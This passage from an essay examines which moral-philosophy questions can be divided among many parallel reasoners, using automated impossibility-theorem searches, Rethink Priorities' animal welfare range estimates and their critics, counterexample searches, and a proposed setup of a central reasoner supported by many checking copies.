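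Quantity covers all 97 steps at once, so nobody has to work through them in series, even though the size of each population depends on the one before. The proof also makes it easy to see where someone could object, for example by denying that a finite number of small drops can turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living.

Computers can search for such conflicts in bulk. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, studied 20 principles for ranking sets of possible outcomes when someone doesn't know how likely each outcome is. One principle is that adding an outcome better than all the others improves the set. Their program searched the roughly one million combinations of these principles for contradictions. It found 84 minimal conflicts, in which dropping any one principle would remove the contradiction. One involved principles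 that three economists had claimed in 2000 were consistent. Another researcher corrected the mistake in 2003 but did not prove that the principles conflict.

This search passes all four tests. Each combination is a separate problem, the result is a yes or a no, and the results only need to be listed. Geist and Endriss also proved that, for principles like these, a contradiction among a few outcomes carries over to any larger number, so the program only had to consider up to eight outcomes. But splitting doesn't make every such problem easy. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) notes that the usual programs struggle with voting problems when there are many voters, because each separate check becomes too large.

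### Choosing which principle to give up

A proof that four principles conflict shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion in a proof-checking program. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by rejecting transitivity altogether, which many others consider too extreme.

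Parent and Benzmüller used the program to test weaker assumptions. They could avoid the contradiction by assuming only that "better than" never forms a cycle. A different weakening, which allows for differences too small to notice, didn't remove it. They explicitly leave philosophers to decide whether their results make the Repugnant Conclusion more or less persuasive.

Philosophers disagree about which conclusions a good theory has to avoid. When the philosopher Elliott Thornley presented *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021) online, the economist Dean Spears urged people to stop writing as if a satisfactory theory had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Without that requirement, he said, a satisfactory theory is possible. Thornley agreed that a theory that implies the conclusion can still be satisfactory, and said that his title was a play on one by Arrhenius.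 In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson argue that, on a suitably broad definition, every candidate theory implies some version of the conclusion. If they are right, the conclusion gives no reason to prefer one theory to another.

This choice seems hard to divide among a team. Someone who gives up egalitarian dominance has to rethink their beliefs about equality, while someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion may have to rethink what makes a life worth living. If justification is holistic, each change can also affect beliefs far outside population ethics. Separate workers could usefully trace how each option would change other beliefs, but their reports would be long, and nobody has a formula for comparing a strange belief about equality with a strange belief about happiness.

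### How Rethink Priorities compared animals

The question of how much various animals can suffer is more mixed. The research organisation Rethink Priorities studied it from May 2021 to February 2023, in a project Bob Fischer describes in *New Open Access Book*. The resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, includes work by philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists.

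The researchers estimated each species' *welfare range*, the difference between the best and worst that its members can feel, as a share of the human range. The estimates assume that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's pain is, so the researchers looked in 11 farmed species for evidence of more than 90 traits, such as anxious behavior and the ability to unlearn a habit.

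This part of the project split well, because someone can look for evidence of anxiety in crabs without knowing anything about parental care in chickens. Putting the results back together was harder. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers turned each judgment about a trait into a range of probabilities. "Likely yes", for example, became 75 to 100 percent.
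2. A program used these probabilities to draw a yes or no for each trait, and added up the yeses. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others. The program repeated this 10,000 times for each species.
3. Eight models turned each total into a score. One might leave the total as it was, while another cubed it. The program then divided by the human score, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
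4. It adjusted the results for how fast the animal may experience time, and multiplied them by the probability that the animal can feel anything.
5. It combined the eight models, treating each as equally likely to be right.

Rethink Priorities reported middle estimates of welfare range of 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp, with the human range set at 1. The estimates were very uncertain, and the 90 percent interval for shrimp ran from 0 to 1.149. Bees scored higher than salmon, at 0.071 against 0.056. The researchers found this implausible but let it stand, partly because they didn't know how to correct it without being arbitrary. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would at least have asked whether this result was a reason to change the method.

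### What the critics said

Several critics accepted much of the evidence about individual traits but questioned how Rethink Priorities combined it. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* points out that the final figures are close to the share of traits a species has multiplied by the probability that it can feel. The eight models mostly gave different weights to the same traits, so they were much less independent than they might look.

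Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, discusses a later version of the project that combines three models. The most important model adds up 48 traits, and he objects that some traits may multiply each other's effects instead. An animal with 24 of the 48 traits gets half the human score if we add them up. If every trait doubled an animal's capacity for welfare, the same animal would get about one seventeen-millionth of the human score. Few people would defend the doubling rule, but we can't work out from a list of traits how far to move from adding toward doubling.

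Carl Shulman raised what may be the deepest objection in a 2023 comment, which the *Long Reflection Reading List* lists among its readings on comparing species. In a version of his elephant and fruit fly example that uses people and shrimp, two theories are equally likely. One theory puts a person's welfare range at twice a shrimp's, and the other puts it at a million times a shrimp's.

| What we hold fixed | Value of the other under each theory | Average | People compared with shrimp |
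|---|---|---|---|
| A person counts as 1 | 0.5 or 0.000001 | about 0.25 | 4 times |
| A shrimp counts as 1 | 2 or 1,000,000 | 500,001 | 500,001 times |

The evidence is the same in both rows, but the results differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Rethink Priorities held the human value fixed, and Shulman thinks this largely determined its conclusions in advance.

A reader suggested using the geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. This gives about 1,400 whichever value we hold fixed. Shulman replied with an absurd parallel. Suppose we compare humanity's mass with one person's, using 12 measures. Eleven are versions of mass per person, on which the two are equal, and the twelfth is total mass. The geometric mean would then imply that humanity is about seven times as heavy as one person.

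Rethink Priorities answered that it had considered the problem and still thought its approach worth developing. It pointed out that other theories favour small animals. On one such theory, cleverer animals might need less intense pain because they can learn to avoid danger in other ways. It also wanted a method that wouldn't let an unlikely theory dominate the result just because that theory implied the largest difference between species. This aim is reasonable, but it concerns the whole calculation, so nobody studying crabs or chickens could have said whether the method achieved it.

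In a reply to Brobin, Fischer calls the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside broader arguments, including one that differences between species are probably small if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. The numbers from the divided work therefore depend on a judgment about the problem as a whole.

The interface also omitted which estimates came from the same model. Rethink Priorities published a separate range for each species, and a reader asked whether the same model had to be right for all of them. Suppose one model gives pigs 0.8 and chickens 0.6, and another gives pigs 0.2 and chickens 0.1. Pigs score higher in both models, but someone who had only the separate ranges and drew a value from each at random would put chickens ahead a quarter of the time. In this case, the researchers can easily fix the problem by reporting each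 model's results for all the species together.

### Searching for counterexamples

Looking for counterexamples to a principle is much easier to divide. Suppose the principle is that a competent adult's consent always makes it permissible to do something to them. One copy could look for counterexamples in medicine, another in employment, and a thousand others in history, law and fiction. None of them needs the others' results, and each can describe a case in a paragraph. Combining their work is simple, since one good counterexample refutes the principle.

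Checking a counterexample is a little harder here than in mathematics. Someone can quickly confirm that a proposed case involves consent, but people may disagree about whether the act in it is wrong. A man might agree to sell himself into slavery to pay for his daughter's operation. Most people would say that his consent doesn't make it permissible to enslave him, though a committed libertarian might accept that it does. So the search can quickly produce a list of possible counterexamples, but somebody still has to decide which ones to accept.

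A thorough search that fails is also useful. Dancy claims that any reason could count for an act in one possible case and against an act in another. If the copies made a million varied attempts and found no case in which an act's being torture for fun counted in its favour, that would be some evidence that this consideration is stable. It wouldn't be proof, because the copies might all overlook the same kind of case.

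### Liberty and welfare across a way of life

Weighing liberty against welfare seems to be at the other extreme. Suppose a future society is considering 40 rules to protect people from their own mistakes, on matters from food and sport to saving and marriage. A separate team studies each rule. Each rule improves welfare by 1 point, and n rules together reduce liberty by 0.03n² points, because losing a choice matters more when few others are left.

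Every team will correctly report that its rule is worth having, since one rule on its own has a net value of 0.97. But all 40 rules together would add 40 points of welfare and reduce liberty by 48 points, leaving the society worse off.

Liberties surely aren't interchangeable, as this calculation assumes. If they were, the question would split after all, because the teams would only need to know how many rules there were, and the society could stop at 17, where the total is highest. But the freedom to leave a marriage is worth little to someone who isn't allowed to earn a living, and the freedom to choose a religion may depend on what schools are allowed to teach. People who grow up under a set of rules may also come to care more or less about the freedoms they lack. Someone therefore has to imagine how a whole life would go under the rules, change some of them, and imagine it again. Many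 reasoners could each do this for a different set of rules, but each would have to go through the whole process.

### Wide search around a longer chain

Most large moral questions involve some work that can be split among many reasoners and some that can't. Deciding whether to fill distant galaxies with barely happy minds, for example, would take proofs, counterexamples and estimates of what digital minds can feel, as well as a judgment about how these fit together. This suggests having one or a few reasoners form the overall judgment through a long chain of thought, while many more search and check for them.

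Before the chain began, thousands of copies would collect arguments, prove which principles conflict and look for counterexamples. The central reasoner would read the best of this and start to form a view. Whenever it needed to know something, such as what a new principle implies about animals, it would ask many copies at once. Other copies would check each of its steps and see its latest conclusions, so they could object without being asked.

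Suppose the central chain has 200 steps of an hour each. If the reasoner waits an hour for the checks after every step, the chain takes 400 hours, or about 17 days. If it carries on while the others check, and one step in 20 is wrong and adds two hours, the chain takes 220 hours, or about nine days. More checkers might catch more errors, but they couldn't shorten the chain below 200 hours.

Depending so heavily on one mind is risky because it may have blind spots or get stuck on its early conclusions. Running several central chains at once, with different models and different starting views, would help reveal these problems without taking longer. If the chains reached different conclusions, people could compare their steps to find where they diverged. But someone would then have to judge between them, which would add time.

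Rethink Priorities' project was already organized roughly this way, with specialists gathering evidence for a smaller team that chose the assumptions and models. The criticism it received suggests that choosing the assumptions and models deserved a larger share of the effort, since a few hundred more findings about shrimp would not have answered Shulman's objection.

### Finding out that a case is in the wrong group

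These classifications are testable guesses. One sign that a question doesn't split is that its answer depends on how people divide it, as it might if one team asked about the suffering of shrimp and another about their rights. Another sign is a consistent gap between the combined answers and the verdicts of people who considered the whole question, especially if those people can identify an interaction that the separate workers missed. When panels vote on the parts, though, the discursive dilemma can also cause a gap, so researchers would have to rule that out first.

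The opposite mistake is to treat a question as one long chain when it could be split into parts. Researchers could look for this mistake by testing whether judgments about parts predict judgments about wholes. For example, they could describe ways of life using 20 yes-or-no factors and have careful judges rate 5,000 random combinations as wholes. They would use half of the ratings to estimate 211 numbers, one for the baseline, one for each factor and one for each pair of factors, and then use those numbers to predict the other half.

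If the formula predicted the judges' ratings about as well as their own second ratings did, single factors and pairs would be enough, and teams could study them separately. If not, the researchers could add the groups of three and try again. Success would show only that the formula matches what these judges think, so if they undervalue liberty, the formula will also give it too little weight. The list of factors might also leave out something that matters.

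Sometimes a policy can be chosen without settling which moral theory is right. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* suggests that, given the facts about the climate, every theory of population might recommend the same policy. Separate teams could check this by working out what each theory recommends. If the recommendations matched, the policy could go ahead while the theories remained in dispute. The theories are much less likely to agree on whether to fill the galaxies with barely happy minds, because they disagree most about very large numbers of lives that are barely worth living.
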